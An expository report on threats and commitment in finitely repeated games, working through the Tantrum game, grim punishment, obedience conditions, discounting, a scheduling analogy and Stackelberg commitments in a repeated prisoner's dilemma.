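# Threats by a First Mover in a Finitely Repeated Game: What Commitment Gains and Why Subgame Perfection Can Reduce It to Zero

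## The game and the two ways of solving it

In game theory, a threat is a stated plan to harm another player if that player does not do as asked. Carrying out a threat often hurts the threatener too. A union that calls a long strike over a few cents an hour costs its members their wages, and a driver who rams a car that will not give way damages both cars. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that someone who makes such a threat has no reason to carry it out, either before the other side refuses or after. The threat works only if the other side believes it, but the other side can see that the threatener would lose by carrying it out.

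When the two sides meet a fixed number of times and both know the number, how much a player can extract with such a threat depends on *commitment*, the ability to fix its future actions in advance so that it cannot revise them when the time comes. Commitment lets the threatener collect a run of payments, but without it the threatener collects nothing, even if rounds are added. Both results start from the same payoffs and assume that both players reason perfectly. They differ because a threatener without commitment can still choose whether to punish when the time comes.

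### The tantrum game

Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022) devised a small game called Tantrum that isolates this difference. It was a test case for the method in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*, which uses neural networks to solve very large games. In Tantrum, a *leader* wants payments from a *follower*.

In each round, the follower first pays or refuses. Paying ends the round. If the follower refuses, the leader either does nothing or punishes the follower with a tantrum, which lowers both players' payoffs. The game lasts n rounds, and each player's payoffs are added up across rounds. Both players know n and all the payoffs, and see every earlier move.

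| What happens in the round | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The follower pays | +g | −q |
| The follower refuses and the leader lets it pass | 0 | 0 |
| The follower refuses and the leader punishes | −c | −d |

Here g is the leader's gain from a payment, q the follower's cost of paying, c the leader's own cost of one punishment and d the follower's loss from it. Ling and colleagues set c = d = 1. In their runs with fixed payoffs they used 25 rounds, with g = 1 and values of q between 1.5 and 6.7. The example used throughout this report is shorter, to make it easier to follow, with n = 10, g = 1, q = 3 and c = d = 1.

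With these numbers a payment is wasteful, since the follower loses 3 and the leader gains only 1. The follower also loses less from one punishment than from one payment, so the leader has to threaten punishment over several rounds to get anything, as Ling and colleagues note. A punishment hurts the leader as much as the follower, but that alone doesn't prevent the threat from working. Schelling remarked that a threatened action need not hurt its target more than the threatener; a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it.

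The leader is also called the first mover because it announces a strategy for the whole game before play starts, although it moves second within each round. The follower learns this strategy and then chooses its own best reply. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example in which a child decides whether to eat the vegetables, and a parent then decides whether to serve dessert. The parent wants the child to be happy and would serve dessert either way, so the child leaves the vegetables. If the parent can make a binding rule beforehand that there is no dessert without vegetables, the child eats them.

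The leader therefore has to announce a rule that makes the punishment depend on what the follower does. Schelling described commitment as a kind of "first move", but in his example of deterrence, a player gains nothing by committing to a fixed action, and only a commitment to a conditional response works. A leader in the tantrum game who vowed to punish every refusal, whatever had happened before, would also fail. In each round the follower would lose 3 by paying and only 1 by being punished, so the follower would refuse every time.

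### One round, taken apart

A single round is enough to define the concepts if the punishment is harsher. At d = 1 the follower would rather be punished than pay, so a one-round threat is useless even when it is certain to be carried out. For this one-round version only, a punishment therefore costs the follower 4. If the follower pays, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets −3. If the follower refuses and the leader lets it pass, both get 0. If the leader punishes the refusal, the leader gets −1 and the follower gets −4.

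A *strategy* is a plan that specifies a player's move in every situation where that player might have to move. The follower has two strategies here, pay and refuse. The leader also has two, "punish if refused" and "let it pass if refused". The leader's strategy includes a response to refusal even if the follower pays.

A *best reply* is a strategy that gives a player the most it can get against a given strategy of the other player. The follower's best reply to "punish if refused" is to pay, since −3 is better than −4, and its best reply to "let it pass" is to refuse.

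A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. If neither player randomises, the round has two. In one, the leader plans to let a refusal pass and the follower refuses. In the other, the leader plans to punish a refusal and the follower pays. The second is an equilibrium even though punishing would be a loss for the leader, because as long as the follower pays, the leader never has to punish and would gain nothing by switching to a milder plan.

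Game theorists say that what happens when both players follow their strategies is *on the path*, and what would happen only after someone deviated is *off the path*. In the equilibrium with the threat, the payment is on the path and the punishment is off it, but the follower pays to avoid the punishment. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes the general point that a threat has an influence even if nobody uses it.

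The paying equilibrium depends on a threat that the leader would not carry out. If the follower refuses, the leader gets 0 by doing nothing and −1 by punishing, so it does nothing. A *subgame* is the rest of a game from a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. The one-round game has two subgames: the whole game, and the leader's decision after a refusal. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The paying equilibrium fails this test because punishing is not the leader's best choice after a refusal. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the follower refuses and the leader does nothing. *Backward induction* finds this equilibrium by solving the finite game from its last move to its first. The leader would not punish a refusal, so the follower refuses.

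Raising the follower's loss from 4 to 4,000 would change none of this, because the follower's loss does not enter the leader's comparison. Rasmusen shows the same thing with a meritless lawsuit that a plaintiff brings only in the hope of a settlement. Going to trial would cost the plaintiff more than it could expect to win, so the defendant foresees that the plaintiff will drop the case and rejects every offer, even if the defendant's own legal costs would be far higher. A *credible threat* is one that the threatener would want to carry out if the moment came, even without any commitment. Neither the plaintiff nor the leader in the one-round game has a credible threat.

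Commitment changes the game. Rasmusen recommends modelling it as an extra, earlier move, so that "punish" becomes "commit to punish". A leader who has made that move has no decision left to make after a refusal. The follower knows this and pays, because −3 is better than −4. The *commitment payoff*, or *Stackelberg payoff*, is the most a leader can get by announcing a binding strategy to which the follower replies optimally. In this round it is 1, compared with 0 without commitment.

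### Origins

The idea of a leader comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), describes a market in which one firm moves first and the others respond. In a 1956 essay that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling extended the idea from moving early to giving up one's own freedom of choice, arguing that the power to constrain an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". Reinhard Selten introduced the test for empty threats in 1965. He explained in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that he had wanted to rule out equilibria that prescribe irrational behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. He also renamed the 1965 concept "subgame perfect" because he now had a stricter one to call "perfect".

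### The two answers for ten rounds

In the game with ten rounds and d = 1, each round can end in three ways, so the game can run in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and the leader could face a refusal at any of 29,524 points. A strategy has to cover all of these points, but in practice a short rule is enough. The leader announces that it wants a payment in each of the first three rounds, that it will punish any refusal in those rounds and every refusal after it, and that it will ask for nothing more after three payments. Punishing in every remaining round after the first refusal is called *grim punishment*.

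If this announcement binds the leader, the follower pays three times, because it loses 9 from three payments and would lose 10 from ten punishments. The leader never punishes and ends with 3, while the follower ends with −9. Both would have had 0 if the leader had made no demand.

If the announcement does not bind the leader, both players get 0 in the subgame perfect outcome. Punishing in the last round would gain the leader nothing, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Ling and colleagues call the subgame perfect solution of their 25-round game "vacuous" for this reason.

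### When the follower is indifferent

The definition of the commitment payoff is incomplete when the follower has two best replies to the leader's announcement, because those replies can give the leader very different payoffs. The usual convention is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and a solution that uses this convention is called a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. A *weak Stackelberg equilibrium* assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. Ling and colleagues use the strong version.

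The three payments in the ten-round game do not depend on the tie-breaking convention, since the follower strictly prefers losing 9 to losing 10. With nine rounds they would, because the follower would lose 9 either by making three payments or by taking nine punishments, and a follower who settled ties against the leader could refuse from the start. If the leader can adjust the size of the demand, it can remove the tie at almost no loss to itself by demanding 2.99 per payment. The follower then loses 8.97 by paying and 9 by refusing.

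Rasmusen uses another lawsuit to show why we should not instead assume that the leader always asks for slightly less. The defendant in this lawsuit would accept any settlement up to 60. A demand of 59 is safe, but 59.9 is also safe and better for the plaintiff, and 59.99 is better still. If the defendant refuses at exactly 60, the plaintiff has no best demand. If the indifferent defendant accepts, the best demand is 60, and a safe demand can be arbitrarily close to it. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) defends the convention in the same way, arguing that a leader can make the follower strictly prefer the desired reply by changing its own behaviour by an arbitrarily small amount, with an equally small loss of payoff.

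That defence does not cover every game. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, restate von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that in almost all finite two-player games the leader can guarantee itself a payoff arbitrarily close to the one it gets under the convention. The exceptions are games with coincidences in their payoffs. The nine-round game is one of them, though a leader who can lower the price slightly avoids the problem. A leader who could neither lower the price slightly nor randomise would have to settle for two payments.

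Bulinski and colleagues also prove that when payoffs are drawn at random, the leader's best commitment almost surely falls into one of two classes. Either it involves no randomness and the follower has a single best reply, or it involves randomness and the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader worse off. The ten-round game has a similar pattern. If the leader demands three certain payments, the follower loses 1 less by paying than by refusing throughout. If the leader can also draw lots after the third payment and demand a fourth with probability one third, its average rises to 3⅓, but the follower now expects to lose exactly 10 whether it goes along or refuses throughout. The leader can restore a strict preference by lowering the probability a little, but it then relies on the follower not giving up a tiny amount to spite it. If the follower does refuse from the start, a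 leader who is truly committed must punish ten times and ends with −10.

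## How threat length and punishment size determine what a committed leader collects

A committed leader collects three payments in the ten-round game because, at every demand, the follower compares what it would still lose by complying with what it would still lose by refusing. The comparison depends on how much the follower loses from a payment, how much it loses from a punishment, and how many rounds are left.

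### The obedience condition

Suppose the leader demands a payment in each of the first k rounds and backs the demands with grim punishment. Take a follower who has paid every time so far and now faces the demand in round t. Its earlier payments are gone whatever it does, so only future losses matter. If it goes along, it makes this payment and the k − t payments still to come, and loses (k − t + 1)q. If it refuses, the leader punishes it in this round and in all n − t later rounds, and it loses (n − t + 1)d. The follower therefore obeys in round t if

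(k − t + 1)q ≤ (n − t + 1)d.

This *obedience condition* must hold in every round with a demand. The numbers below are for ten rounds, a price of 3, a punishment of 1 and three demands.

| Round | Further loss if the follower keeps paying | Further loss if it refuses now | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The margin grows by 2 each round, because each round removes a payment of 3 from one side and a punishment of 1 from the other. In general it grows by q − d. When q is at least d, the condition is hardest to meet in round 1, and a plan that meets it then also meets it in every later round. The round 1 condition is kq ≤ nd, so the largest number of payments the leader can demand with certainty is nd/q rounded down. Here nd/q is 10/3, so the leader can demand three. With a fourth payment, the follower would lose 12 by paying and only 10 by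 refusing from the start.

The follower also gains nothing by stopping payment partway through. If it pays once and then refuses, it loses 3 plus nine punishments of 1, or 12 in all. If it pays twice and then refuses, it loses 14. Full payment costs 9, so the only serious alternative is never to pay.

No other announcement would get the leader more than nd/q payments, even on average. A follower who refuses in every round loses at most d each time, whatever the leader has announced, so it will not go along with any plan that costs it more than nd in total. The leader earns g from each payment, so its payoff cannot exceed gnd/q. Ling and colleagues give this argument for the limit on payments in their version of the game, where d = 1 and the limit is n/q.

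If a punishment lowers the follower's payoff by more than a payment does, threatening one round of punishment is enough to secure one payment. The leader can then collect in all n rounds, and a harsher punishment does not increase the total.

The left-hand side of the condition includes payments that the leader has not yet asked for, so the leader must commit to stop asking as well as to punish. After three payments, seven rounds remain, which is enough threat for two more payments. If the leader could make a new binding announcement after each payment, it could keep asking until round 8, when three rounds are left and the follower is indifferent between paying and refusing. The follower would then make eight payments and lose 24. A follower who foresaw this would refuse in round 1 and lose only 10. The first payment is therefore worthwhile for the follower only because the leader has promised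 to ask for nothing after the third.

### Why the demands come early

The leader can collect a single payment only if at least q/d rounds of punishment remain, counting the current round. In the running example that is three rounds, so the leader cannot demand anything in round 9 or 10. It could demand one payment in round 8, though the follower would be indifferent between paying and refusing.

A leader who wants several payments needs more rounds of threat, because the same few rounds cannot enforce all of them. Suppose the leader left the follower alone for seven rounds and then demanded payments in rounds 8, 9 and 10. In round 8 the follower would lose 9 by making all three payments and only 3 by refusing, so it would refuse. To collect three payments, the leader needs three rounds of threat from the last demand onward, six from the second and nine from the first. The demands can therefore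 come no later than rounds 2, 5 and 8, where the follower is indifferent between paying and refusing. Moving each demand one round earlier, to rounds 1, 4 and 7, makes paying better than refusing by 1 at every demand. Placing the demands in rounds 1, 2 and 3 gives the same margin in round 1 and larger margins in rounds 2 and 3. Ling and colleagues also conclude that an earlier demand always has more potential punishment behind it.

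*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) uses this ordering to build near-optimal commitments for any two-player simultaneous-move game repeated a known number of times. The leader publishes a full sequence of moves for both players, with the rounds that are worst for the follower first and the "treats" last. If the follower departs from the sequence, the leader plays its harshest strategy in all remaining rounds.

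The order matters in their model because the leader cannot privately tell the follower what to do next, so it has to fix the sequence in advance, and the follower can see every bad round coming. If the good rounds came first, the follower would enjoy them and quit when the bad ones began. In the tantrum game, the good rounds are those in which the leader asks for nothing. Seven of them follow the three payments, and the follower loses all seven if it refuses to pay.

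### More rounds or harsher punishments

Without discounting, the ceiling depends only on the number of rounds multiplied by the size of a punishment. Doubling d from 1 to 2 in the ten-round game raises the total threat from 10 to 20. The leader can then demand six payments of 3, which cost the follower 18. Keeping d at 1 and doubling the game to 20 rounds also gives six payments. The table shows how many certain payments the leader collects at a price of 3.

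| Rounds | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 13 | 20 |

Threat length and punishment size are not interchangeable in a short game. With two rounds and d = 1, the total threat is 2 and the leader gets nothing. Harsher punishments shorten the final stretch in which no demand works. It lasts two rounds when d = 1 and one round when d = 2, and disappears once d reaches 3.

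A longer game raises the leader's total but hardly changes its average per round. The ceiling on that average is gd/q, or one third in the running example. The leader gets 0.3 per round over ten rounds and 0.33 over a hundred. The average falls short only because the number of payments is rounded down to a whole number, so the leader loses less than one payment over the whole game. Collina and colleagues find the same pattern more widely. They use a linear program to compute a ceiling on the leader's average payoff that holds for every game length, and the gap between their commitments' payoff and that ceiling shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

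### The leftover fraction

Three certain payments leave one unit of the threat unused. The leader can use it by making a fourth demand with probability 1/3, which raises the leader's average to the upper limit of 10/3. In general, the probability of the extra demand is the fractional part of nd/q.

The follower has to be willing to pay both before and after the draw. Before the draw, it is willing because the expected total of 10 is no worse than ten punishments. After an unlucky draw, it compares a certain loss of 3 with the punishment still ahead. In round 4, seven rounds remain, so it pays. For d = 1, Ling and colleagues state that the number of rounds minus the whole part of n/q must be at least q. If this condition holds for the extra demand, it also holds for all the earlier ones.

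In a three-round game with q = 2, the leader can collect at most one and a half payments on average. It demands one payment for certain in round 1 and a second with probability one half in round 2. In round 1, the follower expects to lose 3 whether it goes along or refuses. If the second payment is demanded in round 2, the follower loses 2 whether it pays or refuses. The plan only just works, because the follower would do equally well by refusing in either round.

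With q = 2.1, the same plan fails. In round 2 the follower would lose 2.1 by paying and only 2 by refusing, so it refuses whenever the leader asks. The leader can collect only one payment, although the ceiling is about 1.43, so a 5 per cent rise in q cuts its payoff by a third.

This problem arises in short games, where few rounds remain after the certain payments. It did not affect Ling and colleagues' 25-round runs. Even at their highest price, 6.7, the leader demands three certain payments and still has 22 rounds of threat to enforce the extra one. The best commitment therefore reached the ceiling of 25/q at every price they used, from 16.7 payments on average at q = 1.5 to 3.7 at q = 6.7. Drawing lots does not help in a two-round game with a price of 3. The ceiling is two thirds of a payment, but a follower who has just heard the demand would lose 3 by paying and at most 2 by refusing.

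The timing of the draw matters for the same reason. If the leader drew lots before round 1 and announced that there would be a fourth demand, the follower would face demands totaling 12 and refuse at once. After the first payment, the leader can safely reveal the result. A follower who learns that three more payments are due loses 9 whether it pays or refuses, and by the usual convention an indifferent follower pays.

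The leader therefore needs a way to tell the follower the result of the draw at the right moment. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) formally defines this kind of commitment as a *Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. Whenever the follower is about to move, the leader sends it a recommendation, which may depend on chance. The follower must be willing to obey after hearing it, and if the follower disobeys, the leader switches to the strategy that is worst for the follower. In one of the paper's small example games, the leader can get 1 by committing without such signals, and 1.5 by tossing a fair coin to decide what to recommend at one of the follower's moves.

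Ling and colleagues solve the tantrum game with this concept. They suggest picturing the signal as an extra move the leader makes just before each of the follower's moves. The signal needs only two possible messages.

### Short punishments and grim ones

Grim punishment can threaten more than is needed to obtain a payment. In round 3 of the running example, the leader threatens a loss of 8 to obtain a payment of 3. A leader could instead threaten just enough for each payment. With a price of 3 and d = 1, it could demand payments in rounds 1, 4 and 7, answer each refusal with three rounds of punishment, and then resume the schedule. The follower is indifferent between paying and refusing at each demand. If it pays when indifferent, the leader collects three payments, as many as with grim punishment. As before, a slightly lower price would remove the ties.

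The short threat can collect less than grim punishment when the price is not a whole multiple of the punishment. At a price of 2.5, each payment needs three rounds of short punishment, so the leader can collect only three payments in ten rounds. A fourth demand in round 10 would have just one round of punishment behind it. Grim punishment collects four, because four payments cost 10, the same as refusing throughout. At a price of 2.4 there is no tie, and the counts are the same. The short threat collects less because the punishment must be rounded up to whole rounds for every payment, while under grim punishment the rounding happens only once, over the whole game. At a price of 1.1, each payment needs two rounds of short punishment, so the leader collects five payments, compared with nine under grim punishment.

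The leader cannot avoid this loss by spacing short threats more closely. Suppose the price is 1.1 and the leader demands a payment in every round, answering each refusal with two rounds of punishment. A follower who refuses in round 1 loses 2 from the punishments in rounds 1 and 2 but avoids 2.2 in payments due in those rounds, so it does better by refusing. The leader collects nothing during punishment, so when a short threat overlaps with later demands, it also spares the follower those payments, which weakens the threat.

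The leader can forgive refusals and still collect three payments, as long as punishing the follower does not reduce the number of payments it owes. Suppose the leader announces that it will punish every refusal until it has received three payments. A follower who delays by one round takes a punishment and still owes three payments, so delay only adds to its losses. The follower would lose 10 by never paying, just as under grim punishment, but only 9 by making the three payments, so it pays. If it refuses by mistake in round 1, it has nine rounds left and would lose 9 either way, so it is still willing to start paying in round 2. After a second mistake, it would still owe 9 but could lose only 8 from the remaining punishments, so it would never pay.

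In theory, however, the leader has no reason to limit the punishment it threatens. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, base their method for computing optimal commitments on the observation that "it never hurts to threaten with the worst punishment possible". They study finite-horizon games in which two players take turns and chance can affect what happens next. Any optimal commitment in such a game has an equivalent one in which the leader responds to the first disobedience by keeping the follower's payoff as low as possible from then on, whatever that does to its own payoff. The follower foresees this and obeys, so the leader never has to carry out the threat.

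### Why the leader's own cost does not matter

The same reasoning explains why c, the leader's loss from one punishment, does not appear in the obedience condition. The follower compares only its own losses, which depend on q, d and the number of rounds. If the threat works, the leader earns g from each payment and never punishes, so c does not enter its payoff either. In the ten-round game, a committed leader collects three payments whether it would lose 1 or 1,000 by punishing. The lecture notes *credible commitments*, from the University of California, San Diego, make the general point that a threat hurts its maker only if it fails to influence the opponent.

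The leader's gain g does not affect the number of payments either, only what each one is worth to the leader. A leader who gained one cent from a payment that cost the follower 3 could collect as many payments as a leader who gained 1, and would still prefer three cents to nothing.

This result assumes that the follower is sure the leader will punish and makes no mistakes. If either assumption fails, the leader may have to carry out the punishment, and a high c can then make the plan a losing one. By contrast, whether a leader without commitment would punish at all depends on c.

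### A follower who cares less about the future

So far, a punishment in round 10 has counted as much as one in round 1, but many followers would give the later one less weight. The usual model multiplies a loss by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for every round that it lies in the future. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, interpret this factor as either the follower's doubt about whether it will still take part in later rounds or a bias towards the present. With δ = 0.9, for example, the follower might expect a 10 per cent chance after each round that the game will end.

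A threat of m rounds of punishment, starting now, is then worth

d(1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵐ⁻¹) = d(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ)

to the follower. As m grows, this sum rises towards d/(1 − δ) but never reaches it. A leader who faces a discounting follower therefore cannot always make up for weak punishments by threatening more of them.

With δ = 0.5 and d = 1, the value of the threat approaches 2 as it gets longer, so the leader can't collect a payment of 3 however long the game lasts. Extending the threat from 10 rounds to 20 raises its value only from about 1.998 to about 1.999998. Doubling the punishment to d = 2 makes a payment of 3 possible, since three rounds of punishment are then worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. If d stays at 1, a threat of any length can secure a payment of 3 only if the follower's discount factor is above 2/3. In general, collecting a payment q requires δ to exceed 1 − d/q.

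With δ = 0.9, the limit is 10, so the leader can collect a payment of 3, but only with a longer threat than before. Three rounds of punishment are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which is too little, and four are worth 3.44, which is enough. In the ten-round game, the leader can therefore demand nothing after round 7.

Discounting also lowers the total the leader collects. Ten rounds of punishment cost this follower only 6.51 in present value, while payments in the first three rounds would cost it 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. Spreading the payments out lowers their present value. But even the most spread-out schedule whose later demands the follower would meet, with payments due in rounds 1, 4 and 7, costs it 6.78, so it refuses to pay in round 1. The leader therefore collects two payments from this follower, compared with three from a patient one.

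As the follower becomes more patient, the result approaches that of the undiscounted game. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), which studies games with no fixed last round, uses the same sum to weigh a punishment of T rounds. The sum converges to T as δ tends to 1, so a very patient player counts every round of punishment almost in full.

Delay weakens a threat in a similar way. Haghtalab and colleagues study a leader who commits to a learning algorithm and wants the follower to respond honestly in each round instead of misleading the algorithm for later advantage. If the algorithm reacts to the follower's moves only after D rounds, and payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, the follower will give up at most δᴰ/(1 − δ) now to influence later rounds. The delay helps this leader because it reduces what the follower can gain by misleading the algorithm.

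A leader's threats work only if the follower gives enough weight to future losses, so delaying the punishment weakens them. If punishment began D rounds after a refusal, it would reduce the follower's discounted payoff by less than dδᴰ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and d = 1, a punishment that started 12 rounds late would reduce it by less than 2.83 however long it lasted, and so could not secure a payment of 3. In the tantrum game, the leader can punish in the same round as the refusal, which is the best case for the threat.

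### When the price changes from round to round

The formula nd/q assumes that every payment costs the follower the same. Ling and colleagues also studied a version in which the price and the leader's gain vary by round and both players know all the values in advance, but know of no simple closed-form solution for it.

A simple greedy rule goes through the rounds in order and demands a payment whenever enough threat remains to support it. Ling and colleagues trained a neural network on games with random payoffs, and it collected significantly more than a baseline rule of this kind. The network fell further below the optimum as the games grew longer, but it still collected more than the greedy rule.

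The greedy rule can waste the threat on one large payment. Suppose the game has ten rounds with d = 1, and the price is 8.5 in round 1 and 2 in every later round. The total threat in round 1 is 10, so the leader can demand the 8.5, but the remaining 1.5 is too little for another payment, and the leader collects only one. If it skips round 1, nine rounds remain, and it can demand four payments of 2. Nine rounds of punishment would be enough to enforce a single payment of 2 in round 2, but the leader cannot collect the 8.5 first and then the later payments, because the follower knows the whole plan in round 1 and adds up everything it will have to pay.

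If every payment is worth the same to the leader and the leader does not draw lots, a simple procedure finds the best set of rounds. The problem turns out to be an old one in scheduling. Suppose one machine has to process a number of jobs, each with its own duration and deadline, and the aim is to finish as many as possible on time. A demand in round t corresponds to a job that takes q_t/d units of time, where q_t is the price in that round, and is due at time n − t + 1, the number of rounds of threat available. A set of jobs is feasible if, for every deadline, the jobs due by then take no longer than the time available. For the leader, this means that at every demand the payments still to come cost the follower no more than the punishments still to come. The two conditions are identical as long as no price is below d. (If a price were below d, a follower who had already refused would rather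 pay in that round than take the punishment, and the threat would be worth less.)

J. M. Moore published a greedy solution to the scheduling problem in 1968. It considers the jobs from shortest to longest and accepts each one if all the accepted jobs can still finish on time. Menezes and Plaxton (2026) explain in *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs* that this gives the largest possible number of jobs on time and, among all sets of that size, one with the least total processing time. The leader should therefore consider the cheapest payments first, wherever in the game they fall, and add each one if the follower would still obey every demand. In the example, the leader accepts four payments of 2 but not the payment of 8.5. Because the procedure also minimises the total cost to the follower, the leader uses as little of the threat as it can to collect its payments.

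The choice is harder when the leader's gains vary by round, because one payment that hurts the follower a lot may be worth more to the leader than several that hurt less. In scheduling terms, the jobs now have weights, and the aim is to finish the greatest total weight on time. According to *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), a fast method closely related to Moore's still works if shorter jobs never have smaller weights than longer ones. For the leader, this means that a payment that hurts the follower less is never worth less than one that hurts more. Otherwise, the leader has to compare combinations of rounds. The book does this with dynamic programming, which builds the best plan for the whole problem from the best plans for smaller parts of it.

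## Finding the best commitment in other games

In the tantrum game, the leader only has to decide how many payments to demand and when. In most games, a round can have several outcomes with different payoffs, and the leader has to decide how often each should happen. Collina and colleagues closely approximate the solution for any two-player game with simultaneous moves in each of T rounds, where both players know T and all the payoffs.

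### A ceiling for any repeated game

The calculation begins with the *threat value* V, the lowest payoff per round to which the leader can hold a follower who plays its best reply. To find V, the leader ignores its own payoffs and looks for the strategy that minimizes what the follower's best reply earns. That strategy may be random. Suppose the follower earns 1 for guessing which of two boxes the leader has picked, and 0 otherwise. The follower can earn 1 per round if the leader always picks the same box, but only ½ on average if the leader picks by tossing a coin.

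An *action pair* is one move by the leader together with one move by the follower. The leader chooses the share of rounds, αₖ, in which each pair k should occur. If pair k gives the leader Lₖ and the follower Fₖ, the problem is to

maximise Σ αₖLₖ, subject to Σ αₖFₖ ≥ V, Σ αₖ = 1 and αₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

This is a *linear program*: the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums, and computers solve such problems quickly.

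Its solution is an upper bound on the leader's average payoff for any T. Any two strategies produce an average frequency of each action pair. The follower can secure at least V in every round by playing its best reply to what the leader is about to do, so it will never accept a plan that gives it a lower average.

The tantrum game fits this form if the leader's move in each round is a plan for responding to a refusal, either "punish" or "let it pass". If the price q is at least d, a leader who always punishes holds the follower to −d per round, so V = −d. Carrying out the punishment would hurt both players, so the best mixture contains only rounds in which the follower pays and rounds in which nothing happens. If the follower pays in a share a of the rounds, the follower averages −aq, which is at least −d as long as a is at most d/q. At a = d/q the leader averages gd/q per round, which is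 one third in the running example, as before.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a leader

The prisoner's dilemma shows what the linear program adds, because each player can gain from the other. Each player cooperates or defects, and the table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Leader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

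Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in the current round, whatever the other player does. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, both players defect in every round and average a payoff of 1 per round. Commitment doesn't help the leader when the game is played only once either, since the follower defects whatever the leader has announced.

Over many rounds the leader can do much better. The threat value is 1, because a follower facing constant defection can do no better than defect too. The leader would most like to defect while the follower cooperates, but that gives the follower 0, and the follower needs an average of 1. The leader therefore has to mix in rounds that are better for the follower while losing as little as possible itself. Replacing a (5, 0) round with mutual cooperation lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and raises the follower's by 3, so the leader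 loses two thirds of a point for each point the follower gains. It would lose 1 point for each point gained if it cooperated while the follower defected, and 4 if both defected.

Mutual cooperation raises the follower's average with the smallest loss to the leader, and it has to occur in one third of the rounds to bring that average up to 1. The leader defects against a cooperating follower in the other two thirds and averages (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 3 = 13/3, or about 4.33, compared with 1 in the subgame perfect equilibrium.

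The follower still averages 1, the same as without commitment. In this game the threat value equals the follower's equilibrium payoff, so the leader can take the whole gain from cooperation but can't push the follower's payoff any lower. In the tantrum game the threat value is −1 and the follower's equilibrium payoff is 0, so the leader's commitment leaves the follower worse off.

### A sequence that the follower will obey

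The mixture doesn't specify what the players do in each round. Collina and colleagues order the play in a sequence that puts the worst rounds first. In this game, the leader enforces the sequence by defecting in every round after any departure from it.

Their recipe repeats the best mixture as many whole times as will fit with at least one round left over, and gives the follower its favourite outcome in the leftover rounds. In their 11-round example, one copy of the mixture takes three rounds, two of exploitation and one of mutual cooperation, so three copies fill nine rounds and leave two. After the rounds are sorted, the leader defects against a cooperating follower for six rounds, both cooperate for three, and the leader cooperates while the follower defects in the last two.

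The final reward is necessary because the follower will defect in round 11, the last round, whatever happens. The leader can therefore use that round only to protect mutual cooperation in round 10, when the follower can gain 2 by defecting. If the leader was going to defect in round 11 anyway, the follower would lose nothing by defecting in round 10. If the leader was going to cooperate in round 11, defecting early would cut the follower's payoff in that round from 5 to 1, so the follower is better off waiting.

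The same reasoning proves that the recipe works in every game. The follower's worst rounds come first, so at any point in the sequence the remaining rounds give it at least V on average, and the last round gives it the highest payoff in the game. A follower who disobeys gets at most that highest payoff in the current round and V in every later round, so obeying is never worse.

In a short game, the recipe is more generous than necessary. The table compares commitments for the 11-round prisoner's dilemma. Its first column gives the number of rounds of exploitation, mutual cooperation and final reward.

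| Commitment | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| None (both always defect) | 11 | 11 |
| Cooperate until the follower defects (0, 10, 1) | 30 | 35 |
| General recipe (6, 3, 2) | 39 | 19 |
| Tighter sequence (8, 2, 1) | 46 | 11 |
| Ceiling from the linear program | 47⅔ | 11 |

In the tighter sequence, the follower gets 11 whether it obeys or defects from the start, so the leader relies on the usual convention that an indifferent follower obeys. With one fewer round of exploitation, the follower strictly prefers to obey and the leader still gets 44. The leader also has to keep its word in the later rounds, when it would gain by defecting, so its commitment includes a promise as well as a threat.

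### How close the leader gets to the ceiling

With this recipe, the leader falls short of the ceiling only in the leftover rounds, and their number doesn't grow with the length of the game. In a prisoner's dilemma of 1,100 rounds, the leader averages about 4.325, within 0.01 of the ceiling. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Collina and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most 2N/T, where N is the length of one copy of the mixture and T is the number of rounds. However, N can grow exponentially with the number of moves each player has, so in a game with many moves the bound can be too loose to be useful unless T is extremely large.

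They therefore give another method, which draws T − 1 action pairs at random from the best mixture. If the draw leaves the follower's average below V, the method replaces some of the follower's worst pairs with the follower's favourite. It then sorts the pairs and adds one reward at the end. With high probability, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/T^0.25, however many moves there are. This is slow, since the game must be 16 times as long to halve the bound.

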